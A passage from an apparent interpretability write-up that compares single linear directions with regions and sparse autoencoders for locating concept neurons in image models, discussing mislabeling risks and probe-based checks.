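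The best F1 tended to be lower when a region contained more of another cluster, with a rank correlation of about −0.74. When a region contained another whole cluster, the neurons chosen for the intended cluster matched a different cluster better at least 80% of the time, so someone naming these neurons from their activations would usually choose the wrong label. The regions could also make one cluster look like a subtype of another, although the labels had no such hierarchy.

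### The case for one direction

A single direction is simple enough to check. Researchers can test it on new pictures, compare it with directions from other regimes, or plot where it responds across the grid. A sparse autoencoder requires them to make far more choices, and Sonthalia and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such autoencoders recover the true concept directions.

One hyperplane also often works well. Nicolson and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise in later layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to ten ImageNet classes, and tench had the lowest error. The best tench neuron's low score is therefore probably due to the directions the autoencoder learned rather than a need for several hyperplanes.

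Regions had their largest advantage over single directions in the deepest layers, which is the strongest evidence against relying on one direction there. But part of that advantage may come from probes that learned which classes have the concept. A practical approach is to fit a hyperplane first, then compare it with a flexible probe on held-out pictures. If the flexible probe does much better on the real concept but not on arbitrary groups of classes, that is a good reason to look for more than one direction.
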